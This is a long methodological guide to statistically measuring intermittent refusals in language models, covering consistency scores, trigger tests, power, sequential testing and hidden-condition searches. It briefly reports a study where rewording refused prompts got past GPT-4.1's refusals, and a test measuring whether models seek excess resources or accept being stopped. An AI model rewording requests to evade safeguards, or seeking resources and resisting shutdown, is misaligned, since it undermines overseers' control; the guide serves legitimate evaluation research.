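In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) took prompts that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had refused, reworded each one 25 times and computed the entropy of the labels across the rewordings. GPT-4.1 refused 94.7% of the reworded prompts, but 31.8% of the original prompts had at least one rewording that it did not refuse. If every run had the same 5.3% chance of a non-refusal, that share would be about 74%, so the non-refusals clustered on certain requests. Each rewording was run only once, so the entropy cannot show whether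 a particular wording mattered or the model would sometimes have answered the original wording too.

### Agreement with the majority label

Larsen also measured how often a single run's label matches the majority label across a prompt's 20 runs, which the study calls ground truth. The figure was 92.4% in the December 2025 version and is 92.5% in the October 2026 revision. The tested run is one of the 20 that define the majority, so this figure is the average share of runs that have the majority label. If 14 of a prompt's 20 runs are refusals, a run picked at random from the 20 matches the majority 70% of the time. The figure therefore does not show that a single run is wrong about 7.5% of the time.

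The results at fixed temperatures confirm this. The average majority shares at the four temperatures, from lowest to highest, were 0.977, 0.959, 0.950 and 0.942. The agreement of a single run with the majority of five was 97.7%, 95.9%, 95.0% and 94.2%. (The average majority share over all 20 runs was 0.946 for the four models together, so the 92.5% probably comes from a different set of models or labels.)

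Agreement has to rise as the small sample grows, because the sample becomes a larger part of the set that defines the right answer. At a fixed temperature, the majority label from all five runs matches itself 100% of the time. The same is true of all 20 runs, apart from ties. This would happen even if every label were decided by a coin toss, so it does not show that 20 runs are enough. A fair test would compare the small sample with a separate and much larger set of runs.

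The December 2025 version used this agreement curve to recommend at least three runs per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions. The October 2026 revision changed the run counts in its results, but its discussion and conclusion still recommend at least three.

Three runs are usually enough for prompts that the model nearly always refuses or nearly always answers, which make up most of Larsen's set, but they work poorly for intermittent refusals. If a prompt has a 40% chance of being refused, at least two of three runs will be refusals 35% of the time. Even with ten runs, the majority label is wrong about 27% of the time if the tester breaks ties at random. For a prompt with a 5% chance of being refused, the majority label is nearly always right but doesn't show that the model ever refuses, and even ten runs would contain no refusals 60% of the time.

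### Consistent models can still have triggers

A constant refusal probability can produce a high flip rate on its own, so a high flip rate is not evidence of a trigger. A trigger can also be present when the flip rate is low. If a model always refuses a prompt that contains a certain word and always answers the same prompt without it, repeated runs of either version will never flip.

One example is *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026), which asked four commercial models to deflect 80 claims with rhetorical fallacies, using 15 wordings of the request. Each model responded to each of the resulting 1,200 prompts five times at a temperature of 1. This is how often GPT-5.5 refused the prompts.

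| Refusals in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts | 44.1% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 48.4% |

GPT-5.5 refused 52.8% of the time overall. If every prompt had that refusal probability, about 94% of prompts would flip over five runs, but only 7.5% did. Pairwise agreement was 96.6%, and the model looks very steady by any of the consistency scores.

GPT-5.5's refusals depended heavily on wording. One set of prompts asked for whataboutism (answering a criticism by pointing to someone else's wrongdoing). GPT-5.5 refused the plain request in 3.5% of runs, but it refused in every run when the same request began with "I'm running a political campaign." Pairwise agreement computed separately for each wording would be about 93% or more for the plain request and 100% for the political one, and neither figure would show the effect of the added sentence.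 A tester who pooled the two wordings would see both refusals and answers for nearly every prompt and might conclude that the model refuses at random. The tester has to compare refusal rates between the two wordings to find the effect.

A flip rate also doesn't show the direction of a change. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, describe this problem in tests of whether models give in when a user objects to an answer, where a single flip rate counts a model that corrects a mistake the same as one that abandons a correct answer. In a refusal test, a change in the system prompt might turn ten refusals into answers and ten answers into refusals. The refusal rate would stay the same, and the flip rate would count twenty changes without showing that they went both ways. Chance can produce the same pattern, as it did in the repeated greedy runs of Zhang and colleagues. Listing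 the two kinds of change separately requires no extra test runs.

### Choosing a score and reporting the counts

The flip rate is useful for screening. Running every prompt a few times produces a short list of prompts that deserve more runs, though the list will miss many prompts with a low refusal probability. Pairwise agreement is better for comparing models or studies, because its expected value does not depend on the number of runs. An operator can use the majority share to judge how far to rely on a prompt's usual outcome, as long as all the runs use the operator's own settings. Entropy adds little to pairwise agreement when there are only two labels, but it is more useful with three or more because it reflects how the less common labels are divided.

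None of these scores can replace the counts behind them. A table like the one for GPT-5.5 takes a single line per model, and a reader can compute the refusal rate and all four scores from it. With k refusals in n runs, a reader can also work out how often the prompt would have flipped in a smaller number of runs, m:

1 − [C(k, m) + C(n − k, m)] / C(n, m)

Here C(a, m) is the number of ways to choose m runs from a, or 0 if m is larger than a. A prompt with one refusal in 20 runs would flip in 25% of five-run samples. Averaging this flip probability over all prompts makes a 20-run study comparable to a five-run study, provided that both used the same labels and each study ran each prompt under only one condition.

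A report should therefore give separate counts for each temperature or wording, along with the labeling rule, the settings and the number of runs. Publishing the count for every prompt is even better, because readers can then check whether the prompts with mixed outcomes share a topic, as Larsen's copyright requests did.

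## Testing whether a suspected trigger changes the refusal rate

To find out whether a feature of the condition triggers refusals, a tester has to compare refusal rates with and without it. The two observed rates will almost always differ a little, so the tester also has to work out how large a difference chance alone could produce.

### One prompt under two conditions

Suppose a user suspects that a chatbot refuses the alien story more often when the prompt ends with "This is for a school magazine." A tester sends the prompt ten times with the sentence and ten times without it, each time in a new conversation with the same model and settings. The tester randomizes the order of the twenty runs, for example by shuffling a list of ten "with" and ten "without" labels, so that a change at the provider halfway through will affect both conditions about equally.

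Adding any sentence, regardless of topic, might also change the refusal rate. A third condition with an unrelated ending, such as "I'd like it by Tuesday," would help separate that effect from the effect of the suspected trigger.

The model refuses once without the sentence and four times with it. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the sentence had no effect. In that case, the same five runs would have been refusals under either label, and only the shuffling would have determined their conditions. There are 15,504 ways to choose five runs out of twenty. In 2,100 of them, exactly four of the five are runs with the sentence, and in 252 all five are. So four or more refusals would fall in that condition 2,352/15,504, or 15%, of the time. Including equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this, giving a p-value of 0.30.

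The same rates over 100 runs per condition give a very different result.

| Refusals without the sentence | Refusals with it | Difference | 95% interval for the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 in 10 | 30 points | −8 to 60 points | 0.30 |
| 10 in 100 | 40 in 100 | 30 points | 18 to 41 points | 0.000001 |

The intervals come from a method that Robert Newcombe published in 1998, which combines the Wilson intervals of the two rates. If the rate without the sentence is r₁, with Wilson limits l₁ and u₁, and the rate with it is r₂, with limits l₂ and u₂, then

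lower limit = r₂ − r₁ − √((r₂ − l₂)² + (u₁ − r₁)²)

upper limit = r₂ − r₁ + √((u₂ − r₂)² + (r₁ − l₁)²)

The interval is usually more useful than the p-value. With ten runs per condition, the sentence might do anything from slightly lowering the refusal probability to raising it by 60 points. With 100 runs per condition, it almost certainly raises the probability by at least about 18 points.

### What a p-value means

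A p-value of 0.30 means that a difference at least this large would turn up in 30% of tests if the sentence had no effect. This is different from the probability that the sentence has no effect, which also depends on how plausible the suspicion was before the test.

Suppose that only one in ten of a tester's suspected triggers is real, that a test detects a real trigger 80% of the time, and that the tester reports a trigger whenever p is below 0.05. Out of 1,000 suspected triggers, the tester will report 80 of the 100 real ones and 45 of the 900 false ones. More than a third of the 125 reported triggers will therefore be false.

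A p-value also does not measure the size of an effect. Refusal rates of 10.0% and 10.4% over 100,000 runs per condition give a p-value of 0.003, but few operators would care about the difference. A large p-value is not evidence that the trigger has no effect, since a small test will usually produce one even when the trigger has an effect. If the true refusal probabilities were 10% and 40%, a test with ten runs per condition would give p below 0.05 only about 15% of the time.

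### How many runs a comparison needs

The chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size is its power. For 80% power when the tester reports results with p below 0.05, the approximate number of runs per condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal probabilities, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% cutoff and 0.84 to the 80% power.

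| Refusal probabilities | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | 29 |
| 10% and 30% | 59 |
| 10% and 20% | 196 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,313 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,834 |

Distinguishing a 10% refusal rate from a 20% one takes about 200 runs per condition, or about 220 with Fisher's test, which is slightly conservative. A tester who can do only 20 runs can still look for triggers that switch refusals on or off almost completely, but will probably miss subtler ones.

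### Comparing the same prompts under both conditions

A result for one prompt might not hold for others. To claim that mentioning a school makes the model refuse fiction about religion more often, a tester needs a set of prompts for such fiction and should run each one with and without the mention of a school. In this invented example, the tester runs each of eight prompts ten times per condition.

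| Prompt | Refusals without the sentence | Refusals with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| C | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| D | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| E | 5 | 9 | +4 |
| F | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| G | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| H | 8 | 10 | +2 |

The refusal rate rises by 17.5 points on average. Without the sentence, refusal rates range from 0% to 80% across the prompts. This variation hardly affects a paired comparison, because the tester subtracts the two rates for each prompt before averaging. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the eight differences divided by √8, or 5.9 points. If the tester had used a different set of eight prompts for each condition, with the same spread of rates, the standard error would be 16.5 points.

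Wang's example of the benefit of pairing uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An unpaired comparison of two typical models needs a difference of about 11 percentage points to reach p below 0.05, while a paired comparison needs 8. Also averaging over repeated runs lowers this to between 2 and 4.

The number of prompts that a paired test needs follows from a formula in Miller's paper:

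N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [V + (W₁ + W₂)/K] / d²

Here d is the average difference to detect, K is the number of runs per prompt in each condition, and W₁ and W₂ are the average within-prompt variances, p(1 − p), in the two conditions. V is the variance of the true effect across prompts. If the effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts and W₁ and W₂ are both 0.12, detecting an average effect of 10 points takes 220 prompts with one run per condition, 51 with ten, and 32 even with unlimited runs.

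### Three ways to test paired differences

The *sign-flip test* extends the logic of Fisher's test to many prompts. If the sentence had no effect on any prompt, the labels "with" and "without" would be interchangeable within each prompt, so each prompt's difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. Eight prompts have 2⁸, or 256, possible patterns of signs. In 12 of them, the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total of +14, so the p-value is 12/256, or 0.047. The paper *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which presents a free software library for such comparisons, describes a version that checks every pattern for up to 12 prompts and a random sample of patterns for more.

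The test assumes nothing about how refusal rates are distributed, but it does assume that the prompts are independent, so ten rewordings of one request must have their signs flipped together. With very few prompts, it can't give a small p-value. For five prompts, the lowest possible value is 2/32, or 0.063. If the sentence raises refusals on some prompts and lowers them on others, so that the average effect is zero, the p-value is only approximate, but it becomes more accurate with more prompts.

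When each prompt has only one run per condition, the sign-flip test reduces to McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts whose label changed. If 12 of 100 prompts change from an answer to a refusal and four change the other way, the p-value is 0.077, the chance that 16 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4.

The *bootstrap* gives an interval for the average difference. Software draws eight prompts at random from the original eight, with repeats allowed, and computes their average difference. It does this perhaps 10,000 times and keeps the middle 95% of the averages, which in the example range from about 6 to 28 points. The method treats the tested prompts as a fair sample of the prompts that matter, and with only eight prompts its interval is too narrow. A standard interval based on the t distribution, which allows for the small number of prompts, ranges from about 4 to 31 points.

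*Mixed-effects logistic regression* fits one equation to all the runs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × trigger + uᵢ + vᵢ × trigger

The variable "trigger" is 1 for runs with the sentence and 0 for runs without it. The term uᵢ lets prompt i have a higher or lower refusal probability than average, and vᵢ lets the sentence have a larger or smaller effect on that prompt than average. The regression assumes that both terms follow normal distributions across prompts. This assumption can fit poorly when a model always refuses some prompts and never refuses others.

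The effect b is in log-odds. A value of 0.81 multiplies the odds of refusal by 2.25, which raises a refusal probability from 10% to 20%, or from 50% to 69%. An operator will usually want the answer in percentage points, so the tester should convert it.

Regression is most useful for complicated designs, with several triggers at once or different numbers of runs per prompt, but it is easy to specify badly. Leaving out vᵢ amounts to assuming that the sentence shifts the log-odds equally on every prompt, and it usually makes the interval for b too narrow. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, first made a different mistake when comparing six models on 1,497 questions. The equation included a term for each question's subject but none for the question itself, which gave a standard error of 1.57 points for a difference between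 models. Adding the missing term reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a simple paired test.

For a single suspected trigger, the sign-flip test with an interval for the average difference is usually enough, and it is easier for others to check.

### Why one big table gives false confidence

Pooling all the runs into one table and applying Fisher's test makes a difference between conditions look more certain than it is, just as pooling does for a single refusal rate. Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication.

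Suppose a sentence raises the refusal probability from 50% to 70% on half of all prompts and lowers it to 30% on the other half, so its average effect is zero. A tester picks 20 prompts at random and runs each one 50 times with the sentence and 50 times without it. If the tester pools the 1,000 runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference appears to be 2.2 points, but it is actually 5.0 because a sample of 20 will often contain more prompts of one kind than of the other. The pooled test would give p below 0.05 in about 38% of such studies instead of the intended 5%.

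Runs can share a conversation as well as a prompt. *The Violation State* (2026), a study of whether a chatbot becomes more likely to refuse image requests after an earlier trigger in the same conversation, applied Fisher's test to 120 requests in 30 conversations with the trigger and 40 requests in 10 conversations without it. The four requests in a conversation may well tend to be refused or accepted together, so the independent evidence could be closer to 40 conversations than to 160 requests. The p-value is too small, but the difference was extreme, with no refusals in one cell of the table, so the conclusion may still hold under a test that accounts for shared conversations.

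Instead of averaging by prompt, one can keep all the runs and compute cluster-robust standard errors, which allow for any correlation between runs of the same prompt. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of refusals in biology research, did this after finding that prompts accounted for only 2.2% of the variance in outcomes. With 50 responses per prompt, even that small share would roughly double the variance of an average refusal rate (1 + 49 × 0.022 = 2.08).

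Cluster-robust standard errors also need many prompts. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites guidance that these errors are reliable with about 50 or more clusters. It gives a false-alarm rate of 8% to 12% for a nominal 5% test with only 11 to 20 clusters.

### How one earlier question changed nine models

Jordan's experiment on earlier conversation turns is a paired test of triggers. In August 2026, nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each received 60 questions that asked for a mildly negative opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has long known about. In one condition, the question opened the conversation. In another, the model first answered a neutral factual question on the same topic, such as what services advertising agencies offer. Each model was asked each question ten times per condition, with the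 provider's default sampling settings.

The measured outcome was compliance, and a run counted as compliant only if both judges agreed that it was. The other runs therefore include partial and disputed answers as well as refusals.

| Model | Compliance when asked directly | Compliance after one neutral question | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | −18.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | −3.7 |
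| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | −6.2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | −15.6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | −29.5 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | −17.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | −34.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | −24.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | −10.5 |

Compliance fell on all nine models. If the earlier question had no effect, the chance of all nine moving in the same direction would be 2/512, or 0.4%. Seven of the drops are individually significant after correcting for nine tests. The other two are for Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.5, which rarely complied even when asked directly. On Opus 4.8, compliance changed on only four questions, and a sign-flip test on four differences can't give a p-value below 0.125.

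The average effect across the models was −17.8 points, with a standard error of 2.0 points that accounts for every model answering the same 60 questions. Treating the 10,800 conversations as independent would give a standard error of about 0.7 points and an interval about a third as wide as it should be.

Clustering by question also accounts for duplicate responses. When GPT-5.6 sol answered the same question repeatedly under the same condition, 23.3% of pairs of final responses were byte-identical, so ten runs of this model on one question carry less information than ten independent runs would.

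The number of questions limited the precision more than the number of runs did. In another of Jordan's comparisons on Opus 5, going from one run per question to ten narrowed the interval from ±12.9 points to ±8.6 with 60 questions. Going from 10 questions to 60 narrowed it from ±19.4 to ±8.7 with ten runs per question.

On prompts from public refusal tests, a neutral first question had no effect on compliance or slightly increased it, so the result doesn't mean that every earlier turn makes models less compliant. All 60 opinion questions follow one template. Jordan only tested neutral questions about the same topic, so the effect might depend on the topic.

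### How the baseline can reverse a conclusion

The experiment mainly tested whether a model becomes more willing to grant a small request after refusing a larger one. The answer differed between models, and for some it also depended on the baseline.

Haiku 4.5 complied with the small request 13.8% of the time after refusing a larger one, compared with 29.8% when asked directly and 0.3% after a neutral question. A tester would therefore conclude that the earlier refusal makes the model less willing if the only baseline were the direct request, but more willing if it were the neutral question. According to Jordan, switching baselines would change the conclusion for five of the nine models.

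Both comparisons are correct, but they measure different effects. Jordan compares against the direct request, which shows the total effect of the earlier turns. Comparing against the neutral question shows how the effect of a refused first turn differs from that of an answered one. A report should name its baseline, and a test of earlier turns should preferably include both baselines.

The baseline also limits how much a trigger can change the refusal rate. If a tester opened every conversation with a neutral question to make the test more natural, Haiku 4.5 would comply 0.3% of the time without the suspected trigger, so no trigger could measurably lower compliance.

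Reusing the runs that drew attention to a prompt as a baseline is riskier still. Testers often study prompts because the model refused them in a first round, and some of those refusals happened by chance. In a second set of runs, the refusal rate on the selected prompts will tend to fall even if nothing has changed. Selection can also make the rate rise in the second set. Jordan chose some public test prompts because they had drawn both refusals and answers in a handful of runs. Compliance was 42.3% in the runs used for the selection and 23.1% in fresh runs under the same condition, a gap that Jordan attributes to the selection. The experiment therefore measured direct compliance again alongside the other conditions, and testers should do the same with any baseline.

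### Null tests and positive controls

A test can fail in ways its formulas don't account for, so it helps to try it on cases where the answer is known. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this with a test for changes in a model's behavior. The test has 30 questions about whether the model seeks more resources than its task needs and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified, with six wordings of each question. It also has 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. A judge model labels the answers, and the software computes confidence intervals by resampling whole questions.

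A null test compares two sets of runs made under the same condition, so the true difference is zero. Kaplan ran one on each of 40 model set-ups. On the questions about resources, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The interval excluded zero in one case for the questions about being stopped and in none for the harmful requests. Five or more cases would have been suspicious, since that happens less than 5% of the time with correct intervals.

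A tester can split each condition's runs from an ordinary experiment into two random halves and compare them. This test can reveal intervals that are too narrow, but not a judge that makes different errors in the two conditions. It will also miss variation between sessions if both halves come from the same sessions. Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model differed by up to 3 points between servers, and some of that variation disappeared after answers based on a misunderstanding of the question were removed.

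A positive control is a comparison that should show a real difference. Kaplan trained one copy of the open model Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice and another on subtly harmful advice. The second copy turned down extra resources 12 percentage points less often, with an interval of 8 to 17 points, so the test could detect a real change. For refusals, a simple positive control is to add a system prompt that tells the model to decline all requests for fiction. If the refusal rate doesn't rise, the test software may not be sending the system prompt.

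Kaplan also reports the smallest change that each part of the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors.

| Comparison | Questions about resources | Questions about being stopped | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 3.2 points | 5.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 8.0 points | 8.7 points | 21.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 points | 11.3 points | 19.6 points |

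(Each row gives one typical comparison between two versions of a model.)

The refusal part is by far the least precise, because it has only 35 questions and no alternative wordings. With reasoning on, Qwen refused 87.1% of the harmful requests before training on correct advice and 78.6% after. An operator would want to know about a drop of that size, but this test couldn't distinguish it from noise. More questions would help, but a better judge would help little, since the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variation on the questions about resources.

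### Showing that a trigger makes no real difference

Sometimes the tester hopes to find that a change, such as rewording a system prompt, has no effect. A p-value above 0.05 isn't enough to show this, because a small test would give one even if the change mattered. An equivalence test requires positive evidence that any difference is small.

Before the runs, the tester chooses a margin, the largest difference in refusal rate that would not matter in practice. After the runs, the tester computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the tester can conclude that the difference is no larger than the margin in either direction. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

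Suppose the margin is 5 points, and the model refuses 300 of 1,000 runs with the old system prompt and 310 of 1,000 with the new one. The difference is 1 point with a standard error of 2.1 points, so the 90% interval is 1 ± 1.645 × 2.1, or −2.4 to 4.4 points. This lies within ±5, so the tester can rule out a change of more than 5 points on this prompt. With 30 and 31 refusals in 100 runs each, the interval would be about −10 to 12 points, and the tester could rule out neither zero change nor a change of more than 5 points.

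Showing that two conditions have equivalent refusal rates takes many runs. If both refusal probabilities are 30%, an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point difference requires about 1,440 runs per condition. The margin, which is the largest difference treated as negligible, should also suit the baseline rate. If a model refuses 1% of harmless requests, a 5-point margin would allow that rate to rise to nearly 6%.

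Two of Kaplan's comparisons on the resource questions found no significant change, but they support different conclusions. The first compared a Qwen model whose training data was 75% harmful advice with one trained only on correct advice, both with reasoning on. The difference was −1.2 points with a 90% interval of −2.9 to 0.9, which rules out a change of more than 3 points. The second compared Llama before and after training on correct advice. The difference was −2.2 points with an interval of −8.6 to 4.2, so a change of 8 points remains possible.

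Even the first conclusion needs some caution, because the two Qwen models ran on different servers and the interval doesn't include the variation of up to 3 points between servers. The conclusion also holds only for the tested settings. With reasoning switched off, the same two models differed by 30 points.

### Looking at the results before the test is over

If researchers check the p-value as runs arrive and stop once it falls below 0.05, each extra check increases the chance of a false alarm. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly this chance grows when two treatments are equally good and researchers test at the 5% level after each of several equal batches of patients.

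| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

A tester who makes 200 runs per condition and checks the results after every 20 has about a 19% chance of reporting a trigger that doesn't exist.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance and test once. If testers want to be able to stop early, they can use Pocock's method, which sets the number of checks beforehand and applies a stricter p-value cutoff at each one, such as 0.0158 for five checks or 0.0106 for ten. Pocock applied this to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma with five planned checks. At the fifth check, 23 of 67 patients had responded to one combination and 31 of 59 to the other, which gives a p-value of 0.039. This would be significant in an ordinary test, but it is above the 0.0158 cutoff, and Pocock called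 the result interesting but inconclusive.

O'Brien and Fleming's alternative is very strict at first and relaxes later. For five checks, the cutoffs are about 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.0084, 0.023 and 0.041. Stopping early requires very strong evidence, but a test that runs to the end is almost as powerful as one without early checks. In an example from *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, allowing one early check raised the maximum sample size from 500 to at most 519. This rule suits a tester who expects to finish the test, while Pocock's is better for stopping early if the trigger may be strong.

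Newer methods let the tester check the results any number of times, without a schedule. They work like a series of bets. To test the school-magazine sentence, the tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and makes runs in pairs, one with the sentence and one without. If the model refuses in both runs or answers in both, the stake stays the same. If it refuses only in the run with the sentence, the stake grows by half, and if it refuses only in the run without it, the stake falls by half.

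If the sentence has no effect, the last two outcomes are equally likely, so the stake doesn't grow on average. By a theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The tester can therefore check after every pair and report a trigger once the stake reaches 20, while keeping the false-alarm rate within that limit. Eight winning pairs with no losses bring the stake to 25.6. If the sentence raises the refusal probability from 10% to 40%, the test needs about 30 pairs on average. To look for a decrease as well, the tester can run a second stake that bets the other way and report a trigger only when either stake reaches 40.

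*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) extends this kind of betting to equivalence testing. The method tests whether an update raised a model's accuracy, lowered it or changed it by no more than a chosen margin. The chance of a wrong decision stays below a set limit no matter when the tester stops. A refusal test could use the same three outcomes.

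The method also uses a judge's predictions to choose which responses people should label by hand. Zhou and colleagues warn against the common approach of concentrating on responses where the judge is unsure. A confident judge can still be wrong, and if people rarely check its confident labels, each error they find must be given a large weight. The bets then have to stay small, so the test takes longer.

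A test that stops early tends to overstate the true difference in refusal rates, even when the false-alarm rate is under control, because it is more likely to stop when chance has inflated the observed difference. A tester who needs to know how strong a trigger is, and not only that it exists, should then do a fixed number of fresh runs and estimate the difference from those alone.

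## Searching for a trigger that is not yet known

Reports of intermittent refusals usually don't include a cause. For example, an operator might hear that its chatbot "sometimes refuses" fiction about religion, send one such request 200 times, and get 20 refusals. The operator doesn't have two conditions to compare yet, so it has to find out whether anything besides sampling noise is causing the refusals before trying to identify the trigger.

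### Why more runs can't reveal a hidden condition

Say that a condition the tester can't see is present in a share h of runs, and that the refusal probability is p₁ when it is present and p₀ when it is absent. The overall refusal probability is

p = h × p₁ + (1 − h) × p₀

With h = 20%, p₁ = 45% and p₀ = 1.25%, this comes to 10%. If the condition occurs independently on each run, every run has the same 10% chance of a refusal, whatever happened on the other runs. As with the stored note that an app inserts at random, the tester cannot use the number or order of refusals to distinguish this case from a fixed refusal probability of 10%, however many runs they make.

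Grouping the runs helps if the runs in a group share the hidden condition. When the condition stays fixed within a session, the chance that two runs from the same session are both refusals is

p² + h(1 − h)(p₁ − p₀)²

The added term is the variance of the refusal probability across sessions. In the example, it raises the chance of a double refusal from 1% to about 4%, so refusals cluster in some sessions.

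A case from November 2026 shows how completely a trigger can be hidden. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. In one task, the outcomes were the share of decisions an AI system may make without human review. Claude Opus 5.5 refused this task on 89% of calls when the prompt listed the gamble first, and on 1% when it listed the sure option first. The safety filter gave no reason. Test designers often shuffle the order of options to cancel out any preference for the first one. A tester who did this on every call and saved only the responses would see refusals about 45% of the time, with no visible pattern. If the tester also saved the order, a few dozen calls would be enough to find the cause.

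### Testing whether sessions differ more than chance allows

The operator in the example could send its 200 runs in ten sessions of 20. Imagine that the sessions produce 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 9 and 9 refusals. A dispersion test compares the spread of these counts with the spread that a constant refusal probability would produce:

χ² = Σ (kⱼ − m × r)² / [m × r × (1 − r)]

Here kⱼ is the number of refusals in session j, m is the number of runs per session and r is the overall refusal rate. With r = 10% and m = 20, each session should have about 2 refusals, with a variance of 1.8. The squared distances from 2 add up to 124, and 124 / 1.8 is about 69.

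If the refusal probability were constant, this statistic would follow a chi-square distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of sessions. It would average 9 and exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time. A value of 69 has a p-value of about 1 in 40 billion, so a constant probability is implausible.

The chi-square distribution is only a rough approximation when the expected number of refusals per session is this small. A tester can instead shuffle the 200 labels among the sessions thousands of times and count how often the statistic reaches 69. The conclusion here is the same with either method, because at a steady 10% refusal rate, only about one in 17,000 sessions of 20 runs would contain nine or more refusals, and two of these ten sessions did.

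The model refused 45% of the time in two of these sessions and about 1% of the time in the other eight, so the pooled rate of 10% describes none of them well.

The test needs enough sessions as well as enough runs in each. If the hidden condition is present in one session in five, there is an 11% chance that none of ten sessions will have it, and a 33% chance that none of five will. But splitting the same 200 runs into 100 sessions of two leaves too few runs in each. The tester would expect about four sessions with two refusals, compared with one by chance, which is weak evidence of a hidden condition.

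An ordinary result, such as a chi-square of 8, doesn't rule out a trigger, because the triggering condition may have changed within sessions or stayed the same across all ten.

### What to record

The dispersion test can't identify what differed between the sessions. To find that out, the tester has to compare the records of sessions with many refusals to those of sessions with few, so the records must exist before anyone knows which details matter.

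| Record for every run | Hidden condition it could expose |
|---|---|
| Date and time | An update or changed setting partway through the test |
| Exact model version | A newer model behind an unchanged name |
| Endpoint and serving company | Different software, default settings or safety filters |
| Full system prompt | Inserted notes, or instructions that someone has edited |
| Account | Stored memories, or checks that depend on the user's history |
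| Earlier turns, files and search results | Sensitive text or earlier refusals in the context |
| Language of the prompt and interface | Different refusal behavior in different languages |

Changes in model version are easy to overlook. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. In Jordan's experiment on earlier turns, only one of the nine model names referred to a fixed version, so anyone who repeats the work with the other eight will test whatever version the provider is serving at the time.

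The first detail in the records that matches the two refusal-heavy sessions may match them by luck. There are 45 ways to choose two sessions out of ten, so if 20 unrelated details were each present in exactly two sessions, the chance that at least one matched by luck would be 36%. A match is therefore only a suspicion, and the tester should check it by switching the detail on and off in new sessions. If the detail can't be switched, as with the time of day, the tester can predict in advance which new sessions will have more refusals.

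Refusal rates in logs of real traffic are harder to interpret, because different groups of users also ask for different things. A higher refusal rate in one language may only mean that its speakers send more borderline requests. Sending the same requests in each language rules out that explanation.

### Prompts picked because the model refused them

Many searches start from a list of refused prompts, which is misleading if it comes from a single pass. If a tester runs 1,000 prompts once and each has a 2% refusal probability, the model will refuse about 20 of them. On a rerun, each of those 20 has a 98% chance of getting an answer, and in about two reruns out of three the model will answer all of them. A developer who edited the system prompt between the two runs would think the edit had fixed the problem.

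Looking for a theme in the 20 refused prompts is just as risky, since almost any 20 prompts have something in common. A theme is worth pursuing only if it is clearly more common among the refused prompts than among the other 980.

Jordan dealt with this by adding a second stage to the one-pass screen of 7,664 prompts. Every prompt that a model refused, except those in the harmful sets, went back to that model four more times. A prompt counted as mixed if the two judges agreed on at least three of the four new labels and those labels included both a refusal and a non-refusal.

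| Model | Refused prompts sent again | Prompts with enough agreed labels | Mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 354 | 297 | 30 (10.1%) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1,403 | 1,311 | 144 (11.0%) |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 568 | 462 | 9 (1.9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,025 | 833 | 75 (9.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 774 | 702 | 105 (15.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 394 | 336 | 37 (11.0%) |

Jordan concludes that a first refusal is usually stable, so these prompts are unlike the 1,000 in the example. The percentages are rough, because the judges disagreed most on borderline responses. Under the most permissive rule for disputed labels, the mixed share rises to between 22% and 35% for every model. Four new runs are also too few to show that a refusal is certain, since a prompt with a 90% chance of being refused will be refused all four times 66% of the time.

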